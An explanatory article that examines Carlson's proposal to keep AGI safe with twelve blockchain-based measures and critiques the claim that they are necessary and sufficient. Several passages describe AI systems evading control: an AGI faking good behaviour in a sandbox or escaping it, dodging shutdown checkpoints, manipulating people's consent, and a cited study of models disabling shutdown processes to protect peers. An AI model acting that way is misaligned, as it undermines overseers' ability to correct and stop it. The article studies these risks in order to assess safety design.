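# Carlson's proposal for safe AGI via distributed ledger technology

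## What did Carlson propose, and why on a blockchain?

In July 2019, Kristen W. Carlson, a researcher in the neurosimulation group of the neurosurgery department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and Harvard Medical School, published a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe for humans. Carlson uses AGI to mean AI that exceeds human abilities in general. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (Carlson, 2019) lists twelve safety measures and puts most of them on a blockchain, a record shared by many computers that no single computer can alter unnoticed. Carlson calls the measures "axioms", though they are things to build rather than self-evident truths. Carlson claims that the twelve together are necessary and sufficient to keep various AGI scenarios from harming humanity and to align the goals of AGI with human goals. The paper appeared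 in *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*, in a special issue on coordination and strategy for artificial superintelligence.

Carlson's proposed measures range from licenses for AGI technology to organized boycotts of systems that misbehave. Carlson expects AGI to come in generations, each a significant technical advance on the last. The central proposal is that every new generation obtain its key components under a contract with its predecessors. The contract would carry human values forward, and software would check its terms.

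### The problem as it looked in 2019

Carlson started from a forecast that AGI would arrive within decades, based on evidence from the late 2010s. DeepMind's program had beaten the best human player at Go a decade earlier than expected. Self-taught programs that played 180 years of games a day had beaten human teams at the video game Dota 2, and others had won at poker, where players have to bluff and cannot see their opponents' cards. Carlson granted that opinions on timing differed and cited a count of more than 1,300 published predictions as of 2015.

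Nobody at the time had a proof that AGI would benefit humans, or even leave them alone. (Carlson's *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* returned to this gap two years later with a different tool.) Carlson worried most about an AI that learns to program itself. Each improvement would help it make the next, a process called recursive self-improvement, and Carlson expected the resulting growth to be faster than exponential. A malevolent AGI might then arise "within a fraction of a second", and might regard people roughly as people regard mosquitoes. Carlson also thought that a military and commercial race had begun and would reduce the control AI's creators had over it.

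Carlson's choice of a blockchain rests mainly on the premise about speed. If generations of AGI replace one another in fractions of a second, the system will have changed many times before a human inspector reads the first report, so the safeguards have to be software that acts by itself. But a superhuman programmer can break into software, and someone can bribe or coerce whoever runs it. Carlson therefore proposes keeping the safeguards on many machines at once, under rules that no single party can change.

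This argument is weaker if AGI improves over months or years, because human auditors with an ordinary database would have time to act. Only the concern about break-ins and corruption would still favor a distributed ledger.

### How a distributed ledger works

*Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), an introduction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes blockchains as "tamper evident and tamper resistant" digital ledgers, usually without a central authority. Tamper evidence and tamper resistance are different protections, and a very small ledger is enough to illustrate both.

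Suppose a ledger has three entries about a piece of AI software, each in its own block. (Real ledgers bundle many entries into each block.) A hash function turns each block's contents into a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. The fingerprints in this example have three characters, but real ones are much longer. The same contents always give the same fingerprint, and the slightest change gives a different one. Each block also stores the fingerprint of the block before it.

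| Block | What it records | Stored fingerprint of the previous block | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lab A licenses a learning algorithm to Lab B | none | 7c1 |
| 2 | Lab B runs the algorithm for 10 hours | 7c1 | e40 |
| 3 | Lab A renews the license | e40 | 2b9 |

Suppose someone at Lab B changes "10 hours" to "1 hour". The fingerprint of block 2 becomes, say, 95d. Block 3 still holds the old fingerprint, e40, so anyone who recomputes the fingerprints will find the mismatch. NIST calls this a domino effect because a change to one block shows up in every block after it.

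The forger can respond by writing 95d into block 3. That changes block 3's own fingerprint too, so in a longer ledger the forger would have to redo every later block. On a single computer, this would make the false chain consistent again, so the fingerprints give little protection by themselves. But every other participant still holds a ledger that ends in 2b9, while the forged one ends in something else, so the forger now has to get the network to accept the forged version.

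Consensus is how a network settles which version counts. A simple vote fails if anyone may join, because one cheat can enroll under many names. *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2014) explains how Bitcoin, the digital currency that made blockchains famous, gets around this "Sybil" attack. Bitcoin ties participants' influence to the computation they do, so a cheat would need to do as much computation as all the others combined. A user can make an honest correction without this effort by adding a new entry that supersedes the old one, which stays in the history, visible to everyone.

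Carlson describes the cryptography loosely, saying that the computers run "hash and anti-hash functions" and equating these with public key encryption. A hash function has no practical inverse, and ledgers use public-key cryptography separately, to sign entries. A user signs an entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature against the matching public key. Neither hashing nor signing hides the contents. This matters because Carlson writes of morality "encrypted via DLT" (distributed ledger technology), when the plan calls for values that everyone can read and nobody can alter.

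### Programs on a ledger

The ledger described so far only keeps records. To make it act, Carlson uses smart contracts, an idea older than the blockchain. In *Smart Contracts*, Nick Szabo (1996) defined a smart contract as a set of promises in digital form, together with the procedures the parties use to carry them out. He added that "no use of artificial intelligence is implied," so the word "smart" is slightly misleading here.

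Szabo's example was the vending machine, which takes a customer's coins and releases the drink and the change. Neither side needs to trust the other, and no clerk or court has to intervene, because the machine carries out the terms. Breaking in is also unprofitable as long as the till holds less money than the break-in would cost. Szabo wanted to build such contracts into any valuable property that people control digitally. Szabo also distinguished reactive security, such as a court that deals with a breach afterward, from proactive security, such as a combination lock that makes the breach expensive in the first place. Carlson sees little use in reactive security for an AGI that changes in fractions of a second.

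The owner of a vending machine can open it and change the prices. On a ledger, the participating computers all run the same program and compare results, so no single owner can rewrite the terms. Carlson lists four requirements for such a contract: a digital statement of what each party must do, a blockchain on which the participants agree that each has done it, a permanent trail of the transactions, and a design that avoids side effects on outsiders. The first requirement is easy to meet when the contract covers coins and drinks, but for a clause such as "the new system shares human values", writing the digital statement is most of the difficulty.

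Smart contracts are one kind of decentralized application, or dApp. According to Carlson, dApps differ from ordinary programs in three ways: no central authority, such as a company or a state agency, controls them; they run on a peer-to-peer network; and they have no central point of failure, because many machines hold the same software. Carlson wants to keep critical AGI components as dApps so that no one party holds all of them, much as no one person should hold all the nuclear launch codes.

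Bitcoin is permissionless, meaning that anyone may read the ledger and write to it. A permissioned ledger, as Yaga and colleagues define it, limits participation to particular people or organizations. Carlson chooses the permissioned kind for critical AGI technology. The choice is hard to avoid, because a ledger that anyone can use cannot restrict access to dangerous algorithms. Carlson suggests two levels of access, one for using a component and another for modifying its code. A contract could require the consent of two thirds of an approved group, or of all of it, before granting access, though somebody must decide who belongs to that group. Carlson acknowledges that some cryptocurrency enthusiasts regard any such control layer as a betrayal of decentralization, but replies that private ledgers are a "critically important tool".

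Carlson sums up the useful features of the technology in six points, adapted from an article on the finance site Finyear:

1. Resistance to hacking and censorship, which comes from storage on many servers, encryption in standard blocks and the irrevocable chain between them.
2. Tolerance of faults, since many machines hold the rules, the record of transactions and the validations.
3. Transparency of the rules and of the record.
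4. Automated smart contracts.
5. Decentralized applications with no central point of control or failure.
6. Validation of transactions by a decentralized consensus.

Carlson calls the first point "non-hackability", a stronger term than any in the NIST description. Tamper resistance is a matter of degree and depends on who takes part in the network.

Carlson deliberately leaves anonymity off the list, as either unnecessary or unhelpful for AGI safety. Bitcoin lets people open accounts without identifying themselves, and many users value it for that. But Carlson's plan involves licensing, and a license means little if the licensor cannot tell who is asking for it.

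### Where the ideas came from

Omohundro, an AI researcher, proposed using smart contracts for AI safety five years before Carlson, in a short newsletter article. The article's examples are modest ones, such as self-driving cars that must follow the rules of the road, automated businesses that must obey securities law, and automated markets that must collect the right taxes. Omohundro called smart contracts a natural way to impose legal and safety constraints on such systems, and added that the work would need many new ideas. In each example, a human law already exists and somebody has to put it into code. Carlson extends the suggestion to systems more capable than their makers, where no such law is available.

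The aims come largely from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 short statements that came out of a conference that year and that Carlson cites throughout. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI that rapidly improves or copies itself, but does not specify the measures. Principle 9 gives the builders of AI responsibility for its moral consequences, and Carlson asks how to give that responsibility "teeth". As one step, Carlson suggests putting the principles and their signatories (1,273 AI workers by Carlson's count) on a ledger, so that only a consensus of the signatories could amend the text. Carlson likens the principles to the Declaration of Independence and wants the field to move on to a constitution.

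Carlson's preference for markets over central control comes from economics. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy depends on is spread among its members and that no planner can collect it. Carlson applies this to a population of AGIs, each of which would explore problems according to its own preferences and trade with the others. Carlson also draws on Ronald Coase, whose 1960 paper on social cost explains that people often fail to strike bargains that would benefit them all because finding a partner, negotiating and enforcing the deal cost too much. Carlson thinks ledgers and smart contracts could cut these costs almost to nothing among digital agents and remove the need for trusted middlemen. The result would be what economists call Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Szabo had also drawn on Hayek, for the idea that contract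 and property law hold lessons from centuries of trial and error that nobody could easily work out again.

The blockchain serves two purposes. It protects the safeguards from tampering, and it provides the marketplace in which Carlson hopes AGIs will deal with humans and with one another. Someone could accept the first purpose and doubt the second, because a tamper-resistant log is also useful under state regulation, and neither hashing nor consensus requires a free market.

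Carlson says a workshop at the computer company Thinking Machines around 1990, almost two decades before Bitcoin, prompted the idea of a "separation and balance of power" among AI agents that compete to satisfy human needs. Distributed ledger technology later gave Carlson a way to build such a system.

### Two versions of the paper

Carlson posted a first version as a preprint in February 2019, with eleven measures. The July journal article adds a twelfth, game theory and mechanism design. Game theory studies choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, and mechanism design is the branch concerned with setting rules under which participants gain by telling the truth. Carlson submitted the paper to the journal on 1 June and posted another preprint, which already included the twelfth measure, on 16 June. The two reviewers asked mainly for a clearer structure and other small changes,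 and neither mentioned game theory in the published reports. The twelfth measure fits loosely with the others, and the tables that match measures to particular dangers omit it.

The economics also changed. The February version cited neither Hayek nor Coase. It also said that a system of voluntary transactions "ensures" Pareto optimality, which the July article changed to the more careful "permits".

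## How would the twelve measures control an AGI?

Carlson's twelve measures, slightly reworded, are:

1. Market licenses for access to AGI technology.
2. Ethics stored openly on a ledger, where nobody can alter, forge or delete them.
3. Morality, defined as no use of force or fraud, also on the ledger.
4. A behavior control structure with human-compatible values at its roots.
5. Unique ID codes for hardware and software.
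6. Configuration items, which are small on-board programs that let components check and configure one another.
7. Secure digital identity.
8. Smart contracts.
9. Decentralized applications (dApps) that hold AGI software modules.
10. An audit trail of component use.
11. Social ostracism, in which others deny resources to an AGI that misbehaves.
12. Game theory and mechanism design, to give AGIs reasons to communicate honestly and cooperate.

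The twelve measures serve four purposes, though Carlson does not group them. Axioms 1, 7 and 9 control access to dangerous technology. Axioms 2, 3 and 4 give an AGI its values. Axioms 5, 6 and 10 keep track of its parts, and axioms 8, 11 and 12 enforce the rules.

### Access and values

Carlson expects states to seize AI technology unless scientists and companies set up a safety system of their own first. Humans would at first license the technology to one another. Later, AGIs would license it from humans, and eventually from other AGIs. Carlson admits that licensing may slow progress and shut out people who would do no harm, but replies that AGI technology is at least as dangerous as nuclear or biological weapons, because an AGI could end up controlling those weapons too. This argument supports restricting access by some means, and Carlson accepts that a state or hybrid scheme could also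 do so.

Licensing requires a reliable way to check who is asking for a license. Under X.509, a widely used standard for digital certificates, a trusted issuer vouches for the holder's identity. Carlson would replace the issuer with a distributed ledger, which is harder to corrupt. At first, humans would identify themselves by face, fingerprint or voice, and AGIs would develop better checks as forgeries improved. The same checks could expose an AGI that impersonates a president, a police chief or a banker.

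DApps would hold the licensed software, but patents could still reveal how it works, because a patent must explain an invention clearly enough for others to build it. Carlson suggests screening people before they can read patents on critical AGI technology, much as airport security screens passengers.

Carlson uses "ethics" to mean the fundamental values, good or bad, that an agent uses to make decisions. Examples include "honor among thieves" and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Morality is one particular set of ethics. With both on a ledger, users can see which values an AGI is supposed to have, and every AGI in a class can have exactly the same values.

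Carlson proposes connecting the values on the ledger to an AGI's behavior through a behavior tree, a branching control structure in which higher nodes determine which actions lower nodes may take. Suppose an AGI needs a rare metal from someone's warehouse. A node at the root checks whether the owner has agreed to sell. If not, the program never reaches the branches that arrange transport, however useful the metal would be.

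Carlson's ideal is a system in which every belief and action follows from the values at the top, as theorems follow from postulates. The opposite extreme is a collection of "if this, do that" rules with no general principle behind them. Carlson would settle for any hierarchy that has values at the top and is transparent enough to show that those values govern behavior.

### Tracking and enforcement

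Carlson would give unique ID codes to the critical components of an AGI, extending a practice that began with valuable things such as land and cars and spread to almost every product in a shop as numbering became cheap. Without ID codes, a license cannot specify what it covers, and an investigator cannot tell which part failed.

Configuration items come from disaster planning, in which companies prepare for blackouts, floods and broken equipment. In Carlson's plan, each component carries a program that reports its settings and detects errors. On a ledger, this program becomes a smart contract that can prevent the component from starting or shut it down. The contract could also hold a "Supplier's Declaration of Conformity", which IBM researchers had proposed as a fact sheet for AI products. The audit trail records who used which component.

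Smart contracts apply the agreed terms automatically, and ostracism is the response to an AGI that breaks them. An AGI trying to dominate the world would need more and more resources, and their owners could refuse to supply them. Carlson proposes petitions on the ledger that take effect on their own when someone detects behavior contrary to the Asilomar principles, modeled on the way web browsers warn users away from sites without security credentials. A boycott needs willing participants, though, and AI participants might not cooperate. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, every AI model tested sometimes acted to protect another model, with tactics that included disabling shutdown processes.

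Carlson proposes using game theory to make AGIs willing to cooperate. The paper cites several routes to cooperation, including tit for tat, reputation and kinship, and calls for rules under which AGIs gain by reporting their findings truthfully and promptly. Carlson's example is the change in US patent law from favoring the first person to invent to favoring the first to file, which gives inventors a reason to disclose sooner. Carlson does not work out equivalent rules for AGIs.

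### One request, step by step

Suppose an AGI asks to use an algorithm for self-programming, the ability that worries Carlson most. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* describes the parts of the process separately, but together they would work roughly like this:

1. The AGI presents its identity certificate, and a smart contract checks it against the ledger. Certificates expire, so an old one is no use.
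2. The contract reads the AGI's declaration of conformity, which has to include an accepted set of ethics and a safety-test record that meets the standard. (In the 2021 follow-up, Carlson adds a comparison with a reference copy of the ethics.)
3. The contract grants or refuses access. Permission to run the algorithm does not include permission to modify its code.
4. The AGI pays for computing power with a special token, which has a compliance check of its own.
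5. The ledger records the use.
6. If the AGI later breaks a term, the configuration item shuts the algorithm down. A petition can then cut the AGI off from other resources.

The token in step 4 is a digital currency for buying server time or renting AGI technology. If the buyer does not comply with the safety agreements, the payment fails. Carlson would also program the token to detect warning signs, such as exponentially growing requests from one buyer or from several related ones. This would give some protection against an AGI that passes every check and then quietly accumulates computing power.

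Carlson wants the shutdown in step 6 to halt AGI development by default until a consensus of researchers, human or AGI, finds that it meets the safety criteria. The idea comes from biology, where checkpoints hold back a dividing cell until it passes a test. Engineers call this a deadman switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. By contrast, a smoke detector acts only when it detects smoke, so a broken one lets a fire spread.

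Within a running system, any party to a contract could stop the component if it detected a violation. This would catch dangers that most of the parties miss, but it would also let one faulty or spiteful party disable a rival. Cells also have checkpoints, but Carlson notes that evolution has found hundreds of routes to cancer, many of which reprogram the cell to avoid those checkpoints. An AGI could search for such routes deliberately, rather than finding them by blind variation as tumors do.

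### Morality as voluntary exchange

How well the checks work depends on the values they check for. Carlson defines morality as the absence of force and fraud. Under this definition, every voluntary exchange is moral, and so is any choice that affects no other "volitional entity", meaning an agent that makes choices. An outsider that stops two willing parties from trading imposes its own values on them.

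Carlson objects that most other definitions are vague, which makes them hard to enforce, and that nearly all are subjective, so enforcing them means forcing some people's values on everyone else. An AGI told to produce the best balance of pleasure over suffering, for example, would have to decide what is good for billions of people. Carlson agrees with economists who hold that all value is subjective, and therefore wants a rule that does not rank anyone's preferences. Under the consent rule, one person could upload their mind into a collective intelligence and another could refuse even a longer life, and no AGI could overrule either.

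The acknowledgments in the February 2019 version of *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* credit unpublished lectures by Andrew J. Galambos, from which Carlson learned to think of morality as non-interference with property. Carlson keeps the spirit of this idea but tests for consent instead, because establishing whether people consented is simpler and takes fewer resources than working out what counts as property and where its boundaries are. This saves less than it appears to, because whose consent is needed can still depend on ownership. If an AGI takes cooling water from a river, someone still has to work out who owns the water to know whose consent it needed.

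The definition does address some well-known failure scenarios. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that makes paperclips until it has used up everything else. Under Carlson's rule, that AI would have to buy its materials from willing sellers.

Harm to third parties is much harder to prevent. Suppose two AGIs agree to build a chemical plant that will poison a town downstream. Both consent, so the deal is a voluntary exchange, and an official who blocked it would be the one imposing values. Carlson does require smart contracts to avoid side effects on outsiders, but as a goal for contract designers, not as part of the definition of morality. Carlson's best reply is Coase's argument that, with bargaining almost free, the town can negotiate a deal of its own. But the terms will depend on whether the town starts out with a right to clean water, which voluntary exchange cannot settle. Carlson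 nearly concedes this in an appendix, writing that "a pre-requisite set of rules may be necessary".

Some people cannot consent. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious accident victim has no agreement with the patient, yet few people would call the operation immoral. Babies and people with severe dementia pose a more serious problem for the definition. If they do not count as agents that make choices, an AGI may do anything to them without breaking the rule. If they do count, it cannot treat them without an agreement they cannot give. A parent or guardian could consent for them, but the system would then need another rule about who may decide for whom. In 2021, Carlson allowed that minors and adults might have separate ethical systems but did not say what either would contain.

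Carlson concedes that the definition "does not solve the case of super-persuasive AI". An AGI that understands human psychology far better than humans do might get people to agree to almost anything without threatening or lying to them. It could even gain control of the world's resources through market transactions, by convincing enough people to hand them over. Carlson's partial answer is that such an AGI could also offer people better choices, as they perceive them. This answer is weak because a skilled manipulator changes how people perceive their choices.

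Force is part of the work of police and military AI, so Carlson would give them modified versions of axiom 3, which bans it, and rely on the other measures. Limits on their use of force would be written into their ethics under axiom 2. The ban therefore does not fully apply to the systems best equipped to use force, and their restraint depends on an ethics text that Carlson does not supply.

### Handing over to the next generation

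Even if the measures controlled one AGI, a more powerful successor might ignore them. Bostrom calls the extreme case a singleton, a single agent that dominates the world at the highest level of decision-making. Carlson says the measures alone do not seem to solve this problem, and adds an arrangement between generations of AGI.

Each generation would consist of many AGIs that compete with and check one another. The technology needed for the next generation would stay locked in decentralized applications (dApps) on a blockchain until enough of the AGIs agreed to release it. They would license it to their successors together with the latest version of the values and controls. Humans would set the terms for the first generation, and each generation would set them for the next. Carlson compares this with the mathematician John von Neumann's work on building a reliable machine from unreliable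 parts, in which spare parts make up for those that fail.

Carlson expects AGIs to cooperate out of self-interest. In the follow-up, Carlson points out that a new generation of AGIs might switch off all its predecessors to stop them from "wasting" resources, so every generation has a reason to bind the next one. But this gives AGIs a reason to protect themselves, and it protects humans only if concern for humans survives every handover from one generation to the next. Even if each handover had a 99% chance of preserving human values, the chance that they survived 100 handovers would be about 37%. At the speed Carlson fears, 100 handovers would take less than two minutes.

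Carlson also argues that there can be no Nash equilibrium with "one overwhelmingly dominant player". In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The argument is wrong, because John Nash proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium if players may randomize, however unequal they are. The case for many AGIs therefore has to rest on the claim that a group of AGIs is less likely to go wrong than a single one.

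### Five hundred votes

Carlson gives 500 as an example of how many AGIs a generation might contain, but doesn't give a voting rule for them. If they followed the two-thirds rule that Carlson suggests for human signatories of the Asilomar principles, 334 votes would unlock the next generation and 167 refusals would block it.

If the proposed successor is dangerous and each of the 500 AGIs has a 50% chance of missing the danger, an average of 250 would vote for release, 84 short of the 334 needed. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of 334 or more wrong votes is less than one in a trillion, so the vote would almost certainly block the release even though each AGI judges no better than a coin toss.

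Suppose instead that each AGI misses the danger only 10% of the time, but all 500 share the same blind spot. When one misses the danger, they all do, and they vote 500 to 0 for release. The chance of disaster is 10%, the same as with a single AGI.

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) proved a general version of this result for AI systems that vote on whether to approve an action. If some condition would lead a winning number of copies to approve the same bad proposal, the chance of a bad approval is at least the chance of that condition. Adding more copies does not reduce this minimum. A ledger would not detect the problem, because every vote would be genuine and correctly signed.

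The value of a vote among AGIs depends on how independent their errors are. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defense program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the test with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the programs had the same geometrical mistake. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. So a vote among imperfectly independent AGIs would help, though far less than the trillion-to-one figure implies.

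Evidence from AI judges is less encouraging. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. The number of effective votes is n/(1 + (n − 1)φ), where n is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, 0.391 in the main test. At the same correlation, Carlson's 500 AGIs would be worth about 2.5 votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model.

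These were language models answering test questions, and AGIs might differ from one another more. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among those with the same developer or architecture, so a generation of highly capable AGIs built on a common advance may share many errors. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that even a varied group can fail together if it relies on faulty evidence, and all 500 AGIs might well rely on the same safety tests of their successor.

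Carlson's second measure adds to the problem because it aims to give a whole class of AGIs identical ethics. In the 2021 version, every AGI of a given computational class receives the same ethics module, and the ledger ensures that the copies are identical. If that module overlooks harm to third parties, all 500 voters will overlook it when they judge their successor. The AGIs could still differ in knowledge and methods, as Carlson expects, and so catch one another's factual errors. Identical ethics may be worth having for everyday conduct, because a single deviant AGI could do great damage. In the vote, however, the majority would defeat a few deviants, so several ethics modules written independently by different people would be safer.

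## Does Carlson show that the measures are necessary and sufficient?

Carlson claims that the twelve measures are sufficient, meaning that together they are enough to keep people safe, and that each is necessary, meaning that no safe arrangement could do without it. Both claims are easy to refute in principle. The measures are not sufficient if even one danger gets past all of them, and a measure is not necessary if it has a workable substitute.

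### From a list of dangers to a list of measures

Carlson worked backward from published lists of ways AI could become dangerous, including one in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorted the pathways by when an AI becomes dangerous (before or after deployment) and by the cause (malice, mistakes, the environment or the AI's own self-modification). Turchin's *A Map* (2015) arranged them by the AI's stage of development, from before it can improve itself to after it has taken over the world.

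Carlson treats each pathway as a theorem and looks for axioms that would block it. If the measures already on the list cover the next pathway, the list stays as it is. If they don't, Carlson adds one. By the end the measures cover most of the pathways, though Carlson allows that some may have no adequate remedy. These entries come from the tables in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*:

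| Danger | Measures that Carlson assigns |
|---|---|
| An AI told to "make us smile" | 3 (morality) |
| An AI that turns everything into paperclips | 3 (morality) and 11 (ostracism) |
| Sabotage by an impostor | 7 (identity) |
| Sabotage by someone with access | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 11 |
| Robots replace humans | "No guaranteed solution" |

Some entries make good sense. The one for insiders leaves out licensing and identity checks because an insider has already passed them. Others are circular. In Bostrom's example, an AI told to make people smile might paralyze their faces into permanent grins. Carlson's consent rule, axiom 3, forbids this, but the AI in the example follows its instruction and has no such rule. The entry works only if somebody has already built an AI that obeys axiom 3, which is the hard part. Five other entries list all eleven measures that the tables consider.

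Carlson defines "ensuring" safety as "optimally reducing the probability of a dangerous pathway manifesting", which is much weaker than the usual meaning. If the best available measures lowered a 30% risk of disaster to 20%, they would "ensure" safety in this sense. Carlson gives no probabilities for any pathway, with or without the measures, so nobody can tell whether the reduction is large or optimal.

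Carlson also offers no experiment, simulation or formal proof, and acknowledges this. Carlson doubts that a formal proof is possible and suggests extensive simulations as the realistic alternative, saying that any set of safety measures, including these twelve, must be accompanied by them. The simulations would run in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the AGI. Bostrom had pointed out that an AGI might fake good behavior in a sandbox or break out of it. Carlson replies that transparent ethics and a behavior tree (axioms 2 to 4) would prevent both. But the simulations are meant to test whether measures like these work, and an AGI that could get around the measures could also invalidate the test.

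### Dangers that get past the measures

The method can cover only the dangers on the lists. By March 2026, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) included 74 such lists, with 1,725 entries in all. It divided the risks into 24 areas, of which the average list covered 8 and the most thorough covered 20.

Carlson used several lists and thought that their overlap would help catch every necessary measure. However, the lists overlap partly because some drew on others. Turchin took most of the ideas in *A Map* from Bostrom and a few other writers, and Yampolskiy cited both Bostrom and Turchin. *A Map* was also a draft, and Turchin mentioned that earlier maps had almost doubled in content after publication.

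Even some dangers on the lists are missing from Carlson's tables. Yampolskiy warned that a group of AIs may be dangerous even if each member is safe. This matters because Carlson's plan hands control to groups of AGIs. The subject is still neglected, and Slattery and colleagues found risks from interacting AI systems in only 7% of the lists. Turchin considered an AI that halts, and a reader commented that this could be a catastrophe if the AI were running all the robots. Carlson's checkpoints, which stop AGI by default, might make such a halt more likely.

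Carlson also concedes that the measures by themselves do not seem to solve the problem of the singleton, and so adds the handover between generations. The handover relies on licenses, smart contracts and dApps, which are already among the twelve measures, but it also needs "a consortium of AGIs whose values are aligned with humanity's", and the measures were meant to produce AGIs with such values in the first place. Finally, Carlson admits that the definition of morality does not stop an AGI that can talk people into anything.

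Carlson writes that there is "no solution" for malicious users who already have the means to do harm. Yampolskiy had similarly concluded that once AIs are widespread, little could be done about those that people deliberately make or turn malevolent. A licensing system therefore has to be in place before the dangerous technology spreads.

To address the replacement of human work, Carlson suggests that people could trade technology to AGIs before AGI takes off, in return for some kind of guaranteed income. This would help people who own useful technology, but most people own none, and Carlson does not explain what they would trade.

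The measures may still be useful even if they aren't sufficient, just as a seat belt is worth wearing even though it doesn't save everyone.

### Would anything else do the job?

Carlson tests necessity by removing one measure at a time and describing what goes wrong. Without the audit trail, for example, nobody can track the unauthorized use of restricted software and hardware. These tests show that a function is lost, but they don't show that nothing else could serve that function. If a burglar gets in after a door's lock is removed, the door needed some protection, but a guard might have worked as well.

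Some of Carlson's own entries don't show that a measure is necessary. Carlson considers state licensing as an alternative to market licensing and objects that it invites corruption and favors special interests. That is a reason to prefer markets, but Carlson thereby concedes that a substitute exists. Carlson also lists six failures from doing without configuration items or ostracism. Three are complete losses, such as being unable to shut down an AGI's modules, but the other three are only a "lessened ability" to detect faults or to deny resources, so some ability would remain. One supposed failure from doing without smart contracts is that a society could not compete with others that use them, but this commercial disadvantage would disappear if nobody used them.

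In February 2019, Carlson called eleven measures necessary and sufficient, and in July, twelve. The two claims can't both be true, because if the eleven were sufficient, the twelfth isn't necessary. The February version of *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* even suggested that game theory might be "the most significant missing axiom" from a set that its abstract called sufficient.

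Carlson also suggests that game theory might replace most of the other measures. The idea comes from a 2006 simulation by Mikhail Burtsev and Peter Turchin (not the Turchin who drew the map). Their simulated agents inherited a type, could see one another's types, and evolved cooperative strategies that no one had programmed in. Carlson proposes that ID codes, identity checks and game-theoretic incentives, together with a transparent ledger, "may suffice to generate the rest of the set". If so, nine of the twelve measures are unnecessary as separate requirements. Carlson presents this only as a possibility, but a proof of necessity would have to rule it out.

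### From "some would try" to "will destroy"

Carlson gives an extra argument for licensing in an appendix of short syllogisms, most of which the February version labels as proofs. In the first, Carlson assumes that malevolent or incompetent people exist and can freely obtain AGI, and concludes that malevolent use is certain. This is plausible if many people have access for a long time.

In Corollary 1A, Carlson also assumes that some malevolent people would use AGI for mass destruction and that some would try to destroy the whole species. Carlson concludes that without licensing, malevolent AGI "will destroy a significant portion of humanity, or the entire species".

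The conclusion does not follow, because people can try and fail. If 100 people each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. If each had a one-in-a-million chance, it would be about 0.01%. The actual chance depends on how hard the attack is and how well others can defend themselves, perhaps with their own AGIs. Carlson needs the further premise that at least one attempt will succeed, but does not argue for it. Corollary 1C, that somebody is more likely to use a destructive AI destructively the more widely available it is, is more modest and much easier to accept.

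Carlson concludes in another syllogism that if anyone can give an AGI its goals, conflict with human values is inevitable. In the weakest form of this claim, Carlson counts any conflict between the operator's values and "any human's values". By that standard, even a disagreement between two people over room temperature counts as misalignment.

### Too many behaviors to check

Carlson suspects that nobody could prove the smaller, game-theoretic set is enough, because AGIs could behave in too many ways. Carlson's argument starts with a formula from the AI pioneer Allen Newell. A system with I possible inputs and O possible outputs can have O^I different behaviors, where a behavior is a rule that assigns an output to every input.

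Take a machine with 10 possible inputs and 2 outputs, "act" and "wait". It can respond to the first input in 2 ways, to the second in 2 ways, and so on, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 possible behaviors. With 300 inputs the number has 91 digits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. (Carlson compares this to rolling a die with I faces O times, but that is backward and would give only 10^2 = 100 for the small machine. The die should have O faces, and one should roll it I times.)

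The count grows even faster when each output becomes the next input. Carlson also considers systems such as neural networks, whose response may depend on the combination of inputs, and replaces I in the exponent with 2^I. The small machine would then have 2^1,024 possible behaviors, a number with 309 digits.

This rules out testing every behavior one by one, but a proof can cover infinitely many cases without checking each one. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting program will put every possible list in order. A similar proof for an AGI would require a precise statement of what it must never do.

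### What the reviewers asked for

In the published reviews of *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, neither of the journal's two anonymous reviewers questioned Carlson about any of this. The first considered the paper solid research but found its organization confusing, and wanted clearer objectives, a comparison with earlier publications, more detail on results and future work, and no first person singular. This reviewer also asked Carlson to move the large tables out of the main text, and the omission tests and most of the dangers ended up in appendices.

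The second reviewer found the manuscript well written and asked for an outline of its structure, a corrected heading, and some introductory text above the heading "To Generate a Necessary and Sufficient Set of Axioms". Neither reviewer asked whether the set of axioms was necessary or sufficient.

### Interactive proofs

Carlson returned to the missing proof in October 2021, in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, published in *Philosophies*. Humans will be weaker than the AGIs they need to check, and each generation of AGI will be weaker than the next. In an interactive proof, a weaker verifier questions a stronger prover until the chance of being deceived is as small as the verifier likes.

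Carlson borrows a textbook example in which a color-blind verifier holds two wallets, and a prover says that one is red and the other green. The verifier hides the wallets behind her back, switches them or not at random, and then asks which is which. A prover who cannot see a difference has to guess, and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly k times in a row is 2^-k, which is 1 in 1,024 after 10 rounds and about one in a million after 20. After enough correct answers, the verifier is almost certain that the wallets differ, without seeing the colors.

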